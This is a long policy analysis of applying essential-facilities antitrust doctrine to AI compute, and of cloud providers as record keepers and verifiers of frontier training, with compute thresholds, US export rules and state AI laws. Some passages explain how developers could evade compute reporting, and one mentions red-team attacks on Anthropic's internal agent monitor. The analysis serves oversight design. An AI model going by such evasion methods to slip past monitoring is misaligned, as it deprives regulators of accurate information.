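Neither judgment used the phrase "essential facilities doctrine". Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds*, an industry association's explainer, traces the name to a lower court's decision in 1977. The best-known version of the test came from a dispute between MCI and AT&T. MCI built microwave towers to sell long-distance lines to businesses, but it could reach its customers only through local networks that AT&T controlled. AT&T, which also sold long-distance service, refused some of the connections.

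At the end of 1973, a court ordered AT&T to connect MCI. An appeals court reversed that order in April 1974, and the next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. A week later the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telephone regulator, ordered AT&T to provide the connections. The episode shows how a supplier can use its power to cut off a customer to serve its own commercial interest.

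MCI sued for damages. In the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), a federal appeals court listed four things that a company seeking access must prove:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI met all four conditions. Copying AT&T's local network would have taken millions of miles of cable, and regulators would not have allowed such a wasteful project. AT&T offered no legitimate technical or business reason for its refusal. The court upheld the finding that AT&T had acted illegally but ordered a new trial on damages. The first trial had set them at $1.8 billion after tripling.

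The US government had meanwhile brought its own case against AT&T, which the two sides settled in 1982 through a consent decree, an agreement that a court approves and enforces. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms, and kept its long-distance business. The regional firms had to connect all long-distance companies on equal terms and could not compete with them. Such a rule, which bars a firm from owning two stages of a supply chain, is called structural separation.

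### Why the Supreme Court held back

The Supreme Court went furthest in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). According to Slawson's law journal article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, one company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. They sold a joint ticket for years, until the larger company withdrew. Highlands then tried to buy its rival's lift tickets to bundle with its own, but the larger company refused to sell, even at the full retail price.

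The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict for Highlands because the jury could reasonably conclude that the larger company had given up profitable sales to weaken a competitor. Highlands received $7.5 million in tripled damages, and the trial court temporarily restored the joint ticket. The appeals court had called the joint ticket an essential facility, but the Supreme Court did not rely on that reasoning.

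Nineteen years later the Court was more reluctant to make owners share. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to share their networks, and Verizon, the local company in New York State, had to accept rivals' orders through its ordering system. In late 1999 the rivals complained that many orders were going unfilled. After federal and state regulators investigated, Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury and became liable for another $10 million to its competitors. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of those competitors then sued Verizon for monopolisation.

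In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a law firm's antitrust claim that Verizon had given rivals poor access to its telephone network. The Court distinguished Verizon from the ski company in Aspen, which had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement with its rival, suggesting a motive to harm it. Verizon had shared its network only because the law forced it to, so its poor service revealed little about its motives. The ski company had also refused to sell its rival something it already sold to the public, whereas the parts of Verizon's network that rivals wanted existed only "deep within the bowels of Verizon". The Court said it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine, and it declined either to recognise or to reject it.

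The Court worried that forced sharing discourages investment, helps competitors collude and turns judges into "central planners" who must set prices and quantities. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), a law review article, criticises the judgment for deferring too much to monopolists' decisions about whom to deal with. The argument about investment is more convincing for a data centre that a company built at its own risk than for Verizon's network, much of which was built under a legally protected monopoly.

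### The European test and Android Auto

The Court of Justice of the European Union set its own strict test in *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian newspaper, *Der Standard*, and wanted a much larger publisher to deliver it through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network. *A Landmark Judgment in the Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, an academic analysis, lists three conditions for such a claim: the facility must be indispensable to the rival's business, the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from that rival, and the owner must have no objective justification. Bronner failed because newspapers could also reach readers by post or through shops and kiosks.

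Google's Android Auto shows smartphone apps on a car's built-in screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and booking electric-car charging stations, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused. It first said that the system accepted only media and messaging apps from other companies, and later cited security and the cost of creating a new template, the software framework that outside developers use. The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

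The Italian authority had tried to fit the case into the *Bronner* test. It treated Android Auto as indispensable because drivers had no convenient and safe alternative, according to Castillo de la Torre's *Android Auto (C-233/23)* (2025). An Italian court then asked the Court of Justice whether convenience was enough. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains that the judges answered the broader question of whether Enel needed to show indispensability at all.

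The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) explains that a dominant company may break the law by refusing access to a platform it built for others to use, even if rivals can do business without it. It is enough that access would make the rival's product more attractive to consumers, although the competition authority must still show that the refusal could hinder competition. The owner may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must create the template needed for access within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate fee. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision* reports that in October 2025 Italy's highest administrative court upheld the finding against Google but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine.

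Lawyers disagree about how far this exception extends. The legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo argues in *Case C-233/23, Android Auto (II)* (Chillin'Competition, 2025) that it may cover any asset, in any industry, that its owner has opened to outsiders for even one purpose. *A Landmark Judgment* accepts that the judges' wording reaches beyond digital platforms, but argues that courts should apply the exception only to those platforms, because owners of other assets might otherwise invest less.

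### A cloud, a private cluster and a body of data

These rules treat the main assets of an AI company quite differently.

| Asset | US law | EU law | Practical obstacle to sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud sold to the public | Possible claim if a monopolist stops profitable sales to rivals | Possible claim against a dominant owner, perhaps without proof of indispensability | The cloud may have no spare capacity |
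| Cluster used only by its owner | Almost no claim | Claim only under the full *Bronner* test | Each accelerator lent to a rival is lost to the owner |
| Proprietary data | Weak claim unless the owner already licenses the data | Strict test, perhaps relaxed if the owner already licenses some of it | Privacy and copyright |

A duty to share is easiest to impose on a cloud that is already sold to the public. Slawson describes a three-part test that a federal court applied when the FTC sued Facebook. The monopolist must have dealt voluntarily with the rival before, must still sell the product to similar customers, and must have given up short-term profit to harm competition. Slawson thinks a rival would have an easy case if Microsoft dominated cloud computing and cut off every AI developer except OpenAI while it had computing power to spare, but that Microsoft would win if it used that computing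 power to make its own models much better.

Slawson's harder example is a cloud company that takes computing power away from rivals but barely improves its own models with it. The company would probably win, because the Facebook court was ready to accept almost any conceivable business reason for a refusal. To show that the reason was a pretext, a competition authority would need information that the integrated company holds about how it used its accelerators and what it gained from them.

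A rival would also have to prove monopoly power. Slawson puts the 2023 market share of Amazon, the largest cloud company, at 32%, and American courts rarely find monopoly power when a company's share is below half. EU law can treat a somewhat smaller share as dominance, but 32% would still be low. A rival might do better by arguing for a narrower market, such as large clusters for frontier training.

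The private cluster is the hardest asset to make an owner share under both US and EU law. In the US, its owner has no earlier dealings with rivals to break off and sells nothing to the public, so a claim fails the first two parts of the Facebook test. Like the parts of Verizon's network, the cluster exists only inside the company. In the EU, the *Android Auto* exception does not help a rival, because the owner built the cluster for its own business, so the rival would have to show that it could not operate without that particular cluster.

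Sharing would also burden an AI developer more than it burdened AT&T. The Seventh Circuit noted that MCI was not asking AT&T to abandon its facilities, but a developer using its whole cluster would have to give up part of it. Suppose a training run takes 90 days on all the accelerators and a court orders the developer to rent a fifth of them to a competitor. If speed falls in proportion, the run would take 90 ÷ 0.8, or about 113 days. A court could easily find that sharing was not feasible.

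Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Android Auto* (2025) notes that EU judges have also dropped the indispensability test for publicly funded infrastructure, because the owner cannot claim that sharing would undermine its investment. A dominant developer that used a government-funded cluster might therefore have less protection against a duty to share.

Data is easier to share because the owner keeps its copy. The leading European precedent is *Magill* (1995), in which the BBC and other broadcasters refused to let a publisher print their programme listings in a weekly television guide. The Court of Justice required them to license the listings because nobody else could supply the information and the refusal kept a new product off the market. Ibáñez Colomo notes that the broadcasters were already giving the listings to newspapers for free. He suggests that under *Android Auto* the publisher would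 not have had to prove that the listings were indispensable.

By the same logic, a company that had licensed its users' posts to one AI developer might find it harder to refuse another than a company that had never licensed them, in both the US and Europe. Courts can also order a company to share data as a remedy for other illegal conduct, as one did in the Google search case. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes some sharing duties on large platforms without proof of abuse.

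The law may therefore give companies a reason to keep their assets closed, because renting out part of a cluster creates customers who could sue if the owner later stops serving them. A reader asked Ibáñez Colomo whether *Android Auto* would discourage dominant firms from opening their platforms even partially. He replied that it was difficult to say, and that such an effect might be hard to detect. Any such effect would be bad for oversight, because a closed cluster has no outside customers with their own records of how it runs.

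### Can rivals duplicate compute?

A private cluster is essential only if rivals cannot build or rent another, and several developers, including Anthropic and SpaceX, have recently done so. Geography is also less of an obstacle than it was in St Louis, because a developer can put a data centre almost anywhere with enough electricity and a fast network connection.

A start-up's inability to raise billions of dollars would not help its case much in Europe. In *Bronner*, the Court of Justice asked whether a second delivery network would be viable for a newspaper with a circulation as large as the existing network served, so the small size of *Der Standard* was irrelevant. By that standard, a cluster is not indispensable if another company about as large as its owner could build one. The American test is whether a competitor can "practically or reasonably" duplicate the facility, which leaves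 a little more room for smaller firms.

The start-up has a better argument about delay. While AT&T was refusing connections, MCI postponed 15 of its 34 planned routes and dismissed almost a third of its employees. JuicePass was missing from Android Auto throughout 2020 and for the first few months of 2021, when sales of electric cars were growing quickly, and the final judgment came more than four years later. Although a cluster can be duplicated, a developer that needs three years to build one may fall too far behind in the meantime, and damages awarded years later would not restore its place in the market.

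All the companies building data centres also rely on the same few suppliers. Because TSMC and Nvidia dominate, advanced chips and their manufacture are better candidates for an essential facility than any single data centre. But an owner that already sells to everyone has not refused access, so a claim would arise only if it began to discriminate.

Mergers could also change whether data centre owners must share. The owners of the St Louis terminals argued that other railways had to use the terminals because building alternatives cost too much. The Supreme Court observed that this was "not true before the consolidation", when three systems existed. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a railway-style bust could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. If a few companies bought the data centres of bankrupt competitors, compute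 would be much more like the St Louis terminals. Competition authorities could address this more easily by reviewing the purchases than by ordering the new owners to share afterwards.

On present evidence, compute in general is not an essential facility, although access to the newest accelerators during a shortage is a closer case.

### Who polices the sharing?

A company can obey an order to share and still make access useless by charging too much or serving its rivals last, so someone has to set the terms and keep checking them. In *Otter Tail*, the trial court kept the power to change its order, and the Federal Power Commission could review the terms of future connections. After the failures in New York, Verizon had to send weekly reports to the FCC and daily reports to the state regulator, and faced further penalties if its service did not improve.

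For a shared AI cluster, a regulator would have to decide the price of an hour's use, which generation of accelerators a rival receives, and whose work waits when the machines are full. It would also have to judge the owner's excuses for withholding capacity, because a customer can't easily tell an accelerator that is out of service for repairs from one that the owner is keeping for itself.

This supervision could restore some of the information that outsiders lose through vertical integration. The complaint against Verizon was that it filled its own customers' orders before those of its rivals, and nobody can test such a claim without data on both. Likewise, a regulator could not tell whether a cloud company was treating outside developers fairly without knowing how many accelerators the company's own model developers used, and when. The regulator could compare the company's figures with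 the outside developers' records of what they had asked for and received.

The information would show the size and timing of a training run, but little about what the finished model could do. A competition authority might need new legal powers to pass confidential figures to a safety regulator.

*Trinko* raises a serious objection to having courts supervise shared access. The Supreme Court quoted the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda's view that judges should not impose a duty to deal that they cannot adequately supervise. Disputes over Verizon's service were technical, very numerous and constantly changing, and disputes over AI clusters would be too. A regulator with its own engineers would supervise access better than a court.

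The Court also reasoned that an effective regulator reduces the need for antitrust cases. How far this applies to AI depends on the regulator's powers. The FCC could fine Verizon and suspend its permission to sell long-distance service in New York. The Federal Power Commission could not make Otter Tail carry other suppliers' electricity, because Congress had removed that power from the bill. An AI safety agency that could demand accident reports but could not order a company to share its computing power would be closer to the Federal Power Commission, so its existence would be a weak reason to reject a rival's antitrust claim.

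### Access compared with separation

An owner that must share still has a motive to favour its own business, so the regulator has to keep watching. Separating the businesses removes that motive. After 1984, a regional telephone company gained nothing by delaying MCI's connections, because it no longer had a long-distance business to protect.

But the regional companies still needed supervision after the separation. They had local monopolies, so the decree needed rules on equal access, and Judge Harold Greene spent more than a decade ruling on their requests to enter businesses that the decree had closed to them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* attributes the industry's later structure partly to the decree. The 1996 Act reversed much of the separation by letting the regional companies sell long-distance service if they met a 14-point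 checklist, which included sharing their local networks. By October 2003 the FCC had approved applications in 47 states.

Separating a cloud company from its model developers would do more for oversight than a duty to share. The cloud company would become an arm's-length supplier with its own records, and developers would have less reason to hide their plans from it. Under a duty to share, the same managers would still control both the computing power and the company's own use of it.

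After separation, the companies would lose some of the efficiencies of integration, and the independent cloud company would still have a financial reason to let a training run continue.

Another option, used in the 1996 Act, is to let companies integrate on conditions and withdraw permission if they break them. Verizon had good reason to improve its service because it risked losing a lucrative new business. This approach would be harder to use on AI companies that are already integrated, because a regulator would have to take away something they own, and they would fight that in court for years.

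### When the shared asset is dangerous

All these judgments protect rivals and customers from an owner's market power. None of the courts had to consider whether the product might endanger the public, since another railway in St Louis or another seller of long-distance calls posed no unusual risk. An order that gave more developers access to frontier-scale computing could increase competition, but it could also spread dangerous capabilities. Some of the developers who gained access might have weaker security or test their models less carefully.

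A regulator could reduce this risk by making access depend on identity checks, security standards and accident reports. It is less clear when an owner could refuse a customer on safety grounds on its own initiative. American courts accept a legitimate business reason for refusal, according to the summary of the MCI test in Stanford University's *The AT&T Breakup*. The security defence in *Android Auto* covers threats to the platform. A customer that trains a dangerous model may threaten the public without endangering the cloud company's systems, and no court has decided whether the defence covers that case.

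Courts would also have reason to suspect such refusals. Google defended excluding JuicePass partly on safety grounds, but the Italian authority found that the app posed no more risk than Google Maps, and Italy's highest administrative court pointed to an internal document suggesting that the exclusion was a policy choice. An AI company that refused to serve a rival for safety reasons would also have a commercial motive. Its internal documents could help a court judge whether the safety concern was sincere, but the court would need technical experts to assess whether the danger was real.

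## Cloud providers as watchers of AI training: the American rules

A cloud company can't refuse dangerous customers unless it can identify them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should make cloud companies responsible for identifying them. They compare cloud companies and other compute providers with banks, which identify their customers, keep records of payments and act to stop illegal payments. Few providers can supply enough compute for frontier training, so a regulator would deal with far fewer firms than a banking regulator does.

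The plan gives providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its buildings, machines and networks against model theft. Ordinary precautions probably stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, it records who used its accelerators and for how long. These records also help investigators after an accident. As a verifier, it compares the records with what the customer has declared. As an enforcer, it slows, limits or cuts off computing for customers that break the rules.

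Since 2023 the US federal government has tried parts of this plan, almost entirely on foreign customers. None of its main AI rules has required a cloud company to check what an American developer reports about its own training runs. The law could have created such a check but has not, so an American developer that moves into its own data centres removes only a potential check.

### What a cloud company can see

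Providers already collect much of the necessary information because they use it to bill customers and keep their machines working. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They sorted the information into five kinds.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
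| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is, unless the details are false |
| Type and number of accelerators, hours of use | Yes | The most compute the customer could have used |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether many machines were working on one job |
| How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some do | The kind of work, and a closer estimate of compute |
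| The customer's code, data and settings | No | What data trained the model, and which tests the developer ran |

Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify because the provider creates them. A customer can disguise the other technical signals by changing how its software runs, but this usually slows the work.

Large training runs are recognisable. In 2024 a frontier run used tens of thousands of accelerators, kept them busy at a fairly constant rate and sent data between them in regular patterns. It exchanged little data with the internet, whereas a finished model serving the public receives questions and sends answers all day.

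Researchers have trained software to tell such workloads apart. One group distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Heim and colleagues doubt this would carry over to a commercial cloud. Researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software.

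Even software that is 95% accurate could overwhelm a regulator with false alarms. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 large jobs on a cloud are frontier training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Each flag would expose a customer to an investigation.

Heim and colleagues therefore use the software only as one step in a longer process. A provider would first list the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model. It would verify the identity of anyone who rents that hardware and ask them to declare how they intend to use it. The software would then check the declaration against the machines' behaviour, and staff would follow up the doubtful cases.

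This process can reveal that a customer trained a very large model, but not whether the training data included stolen books or viral genetic sequences, or whether the developer ran the safety tests it describes. Providers design their services so that they can't routinely read customers' code and data, and customers would object if providers did read them.

Confidential computing may eventually help. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100 accelerator, contain a protected area that can certify a fact about a job while hiding everything else. A developer could use this to prove that it ran a particular test without handing over the model. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully proved these methods in commercial use.

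### Counting the operations

Several governments have used the amount of compute in a training run to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Governments would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover these only after training. Compute is a rough substitute that developers can estimate in advance. It is measured in operations, each a single calculation, usually the multiplication or addition of two numbers. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that 10²⁶ operations had become the standard threshold by September 2024.

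A provider can estimate the compute in a training run from four numbers:

**operations = accelerators × operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of an accelerator's top speed that the job actually achieves. It is well below 100% because accelerators spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 accelerators for 90 days, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% utilisation. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so the total is:

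**100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations**

This is about three times the threshold, which the developer would have crossed after 29 days.

The provider can get every number except utilisation from the bill alone. Assuming 100% utilisation gives an upper limit of 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, and measurements from the machines narrow the range. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations. That looks too high, because about 38,000 would be enough at the rounded speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

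The estimate is still accurate enough to expose a large lie. The bill in this example would cover 216 million accelerator-hours. If the developer reported a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, it would have to explain why its accelerators had run at less than 12% of their top speed. It might say it had used most of those hours for experiments or several smaller models. The provider could then check whether the machines had worked as one large group or several small ones.

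A developer could also divide a run among providers. If it trained the same model at five cloud companies in turn, each would see about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers should share some information with one another and report how fast a customer is computing. A provider could then notice a customer using 100,000 accelerators on the first day, even if the customer soon left.

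### Federal rules from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 included three reporting requirements. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model above the threshold, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Cloud companies had to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a frontier model.

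A developer had to report its training runs whether it rented or owned its compute. A cluster's owner had to report the cluster itself, so if a developer only rented compute, its provider made that report. The cluster rule covered any site with a top speed above 10²⁰ operations a second and fast links between its machines. The cluster of 100,000 accelerators in the example has a top speed of exactly 10²⁰, so its owner would not have had to report it, although it could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in a month.

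The order included no way to verify the developers' reports. A cloud company might have held a record of an American developer's training run, but only the developer had to report it. Heim and colleagues proposed closing this gap by extending the cloud companies' duties to domestic customers. They also noted that the government had no explicit power to make a cloud company stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later prove dangerous.

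In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules that would require cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of the people who ultimately owned or controlled it, a check banks call "know your customer". The rules would also let the government order a provider to restrict an account, or a whole country's access, after a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Critics objected that checking all foreign customers would invade privacy and drive business abroad while doing little to stop hackers. Heim and colleagues would have limited the checks to customers that use enough compute for frontier AI.

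The proposal was not yet a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending the order's reporting duties.

A week earlier, the outgoing Biden administration had issued an export control called the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. A cloud company risked aiding a violation if its customer exported such a model without a licence. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the company should therefore ask whether the customer intended to export the model. This would have given cloud companies a small role in verification. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would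 not enforce the rule.

The next federal duty on cloud companies came from a gap in the export controls on chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers those controls, decided in 2009 that selling access to computing power was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced accelerator could therefore rent one in a third country.

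The government began to close this gap by setting conditions on individual chip sales. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register required applicants for certain export licences to list remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places, and required buyers to screen their customers. A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

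The November rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to certain foreign companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that these are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the limit. At 40% utilisation, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than the 2023 order did.

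To comply, a data-centre operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer and add up the compute it supplies to all covered companies, including compute from linked sites. It also has to keep checking its customers, because a data centre that starts serving covered companies later may need a licence. Operators that already provided significant compute to these companies have 90 days to get a licence.

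| Rule | A provider with outside customers | An American developer that supplies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Report large clusters and foreign customers' frontier training runs | Report large clusters and its own frontier training runs |
| Customer identification proposal (January 2024) | Verify the identity of all foreign customers | No duty for its own use |
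| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, not enforced) | Ask whether a customer plans to export its model | Obtain a licence to export closed weights above 10²⁶ operations |
| Remote access rule (from November 2026) | Identify customers linked to China and other listed countries; the exporter obtains a licence above the limit | No duty for its own use |

The rule of November 2026 also added licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Shipments to qualifying users headquartered in America are exempt, but exporters must report them. An American developer that builds its own data centre in Malaysia therefore faces less scrutiny than a cloud company that rents out space there. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep compute from China, but it gives a safety regulator no new information about American frontier models.

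The rule weakens the objection that Heim and colleagues' plan is impractical, because the government has made businesses depend on identifying large customers and counting the compute they use. Extending those checks to American customers would require new legal authority, since the export control laws cover dealings with foreigners.

### When the developer keeps the records

A developer that owns its data centres is both customer and provider, so a law requiring providers to report suspicious training runs would require it to report its own.

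Heim and colleagues define compute providers to include companies that supply only themselves, such as Meta, and write that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its usage internal. Under their proposal, such a developer would have to keep the same records and file the same reports as a cloud company.

This would close an obvious legal loophole, and some of the technical work would carry over. The owner of a cluster still measures how busy its machines are, to find faults and plan capacity. A law could require it to keep those measurements for several years in a standard form. Managers who falsified them would risk punishment and would need engineers who knew the real figures to stay silent. At a developer with a large cloud business, such as Google, the same staff and software might produce records of both internal and customer use.

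But the definition does not add a second party whose records the regulator can check against the developer's. In the earlier example, the regulator caught a false report of 9 × 10²⁵ operations because the cloud company's bill showed 216 million accelerator-hours. A developer that owns its cluster supplies both figures, so it can also report a false 60 million accelerator-hours, which will make the utilisation look normal.

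Integration weakens the verifier's role in the same way, since the same managers would make the declaration and check it. It weakens enforcement even more, because a developer that suspends itself loses its next model, not just some revenue as a cloud company does when it suspends a customer. Only the securer's role remains mostly intact, because the developer wants to protect its weights from thieves as much as any regulator does.

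Heim and colleagues warn that cloud providers and AI developers have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when they are one firm or close partners. They name Google, OpenAI with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. Their remedies include spot checks and protection for whistleblowers. In the longer term, they suggest licensing providers, requiring them to be independent of their customers, and perhaps using antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships.

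Each of these remedies brings in someone the developer does not control, and Belfield's plan aims to do the same. Auditors would receive continuous, anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, and inspectors would later visit to check whether the machines matched the reports. Belfield would also make access to the newest chips depend on compliance, which could put pressure on a company that owns its data centres but still buys its chips. One proposal Belfield cites would test random chips remotely to see whether they were being used for an undeclared training run.

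An electricity company's meter readings are another outside record. They could show that a supposedly idle cluster had run at full power for three months, but not whether it was training a model or doing other work. Heim and colleagues also caution that power use does not rise in proportion to the number of operations.

A developer that supplies its own computing power should therefore have to report as a cloud company does, but inspectors would have to check its reports to make them credible. Without inspections, the developer would have the same duties as a cloud company but a much smaller risk of getting caught breaking them.

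Outsiders learn little about training runs without access to any of these records, as Anthropic's case shows. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

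An outsider could easily overestimate the computation used to train a model. Suppose journalists learn that a developer has 100,000 accelerators, and analysts assume that it spent 90 days training one model on all of them. They will estimate 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer used only 30,000 for that model and the rest for experiments and customers, the true figure is about 9 × 10²⁵. The estimate is more than three times too high and wrongly places the model above the threshold.

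Anthropic rents much of its compute, so Amazon and Google hold billing records that could be used to calculate an upper limit on the compute used in its training runs. These estimates were wrong because the public could not see those records, not because of vertical integration. A regulator with legal access to the bills could test Kaplan's statement today, although both suppliers own shares in Anthropic. It could not use the bills to check any run that Anthropic moved to its own data centre.

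Kaplan's figures also give reason to doubt the threshold. Belfield expected governments to raise it as training runs grew, and warned that big improvements in algorithms would undermine the approach. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to such improvements. A cloud company that counted every operation correctly would still have had no frontier training run to report for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Heim and colleagues had recommended reviewing the threshold constantly for this reason, and using other signs of risk alongside it.

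### State laws aimed at developers

With the federal order gone, three states have placed duties directly on developers. These laws apply whether a developer rents or owns its compute.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects certain employees who report dangers. Like the federal order, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

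New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a news report from November 2026. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. At $2 an hour per accelerator, the 90-day training run in the earlier example would cost $432 million, so the fine would matter less to such a developer than the publicity.

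New York also requires developers to register. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, regard this as an advantage over California's law because the state at least knows whom it is supervising. But they find no protection for whistleblowers in the New York law. This omission is serious in an integrated company, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report is false. Neither law provides for independent verification, and both states receive the developer's risk summaries without the underlying test results.

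Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a Morrison Foerster alert from the same month.

An audit could replace some of the information a cloud company's records would have provided, and in some respects it could do better. An auditor can ask which safety tests the developer ran and read the results, whereas a cloud company can see only that its machines are in use. But an auditor arrives after the event and cannot shut off the machines. How useful the audits are will also depend on which documents the auditor can demand. An auditor who reads only the developer's framework and summaries has no independent evidence to check them against. If the developer owns its data centres, the auditor would need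 to check the raw machine logs against some outside record, such as chip invoices or electricity bills.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers also use models inside the company long before releasing them, or without releasing them at all, which Kwon and Casper call internal deployment. Engineers may use such a model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. It may have access to the company's servers, and it often has fewer safeguards than the public version. Some developers internally use "helpful-only" models, which they train to comply with any request.

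When an AI system is released publicly, users, journalists, researchers and competitors may notice that something is wrong, but internal use attracts no such attention. Kwon and Casper argue that a regulator then faces a circular problem, because it needs information to decide whom to investigate but can get it only by investigating. They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives.

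The California and New York laws both cover internal use and require quarterly summaries. But Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively", a key word in determining when its duties apply. The laws also don't specify which changes to a model require a new report before the next quarter. A developer can alter an internal model every day because no customers need a stable version. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, data and weights, but its penalties would apply only once a company released the system.

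Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that SB 53 doesn't specify what developers should disclose about internal models. Their proposed list includes the tasks the models perform, how long they work without human direction, and how much of the new code in the training software a human expert reviews. Developers would also report the share of their internal inference that runs on these models, averaged over a month. A rising share could be an early sign that a company is automating its research.

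The figures on compute are commercially sensitive. A competitor could infer from them that a new model was coming, or could respond by automating its own research faster. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only general summaries and giving the detailed figures to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements.

An outside cloud company could help check some of these disclosures. Its records might show a developer running inference on thousands of accelerators while very little data left the cluster, which would suggest that the model was working for the developer itself. The cloud company would not know what the model was doing or how capable it was, but a regulator could ask the developer to explain. When the developer owns the cluster, nobody outside the company sees this pattern. A threshold based on training compute doesn't cover it, because the training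 is already over.

Outside experts can examine a developer's internal systems if the developer allows it. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A cloud company could not have found these in its billing records, and American law did not require Anthropic to allow the test.

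## Microsoft and OpenAI: the end of an exclusive cloud

From July 2019 until January 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. It was also OpenAI's largest investor and held a licence to most of its technology. Microsoft could therefore have acted as the record keeper, verifier and enforcer that Heim and colleagues describe, although no American law required it to. OpenAI has since spread its computing among several companies, so its history can be used to compare oversight under one supplier with oversight under many.

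### From one cloud to many

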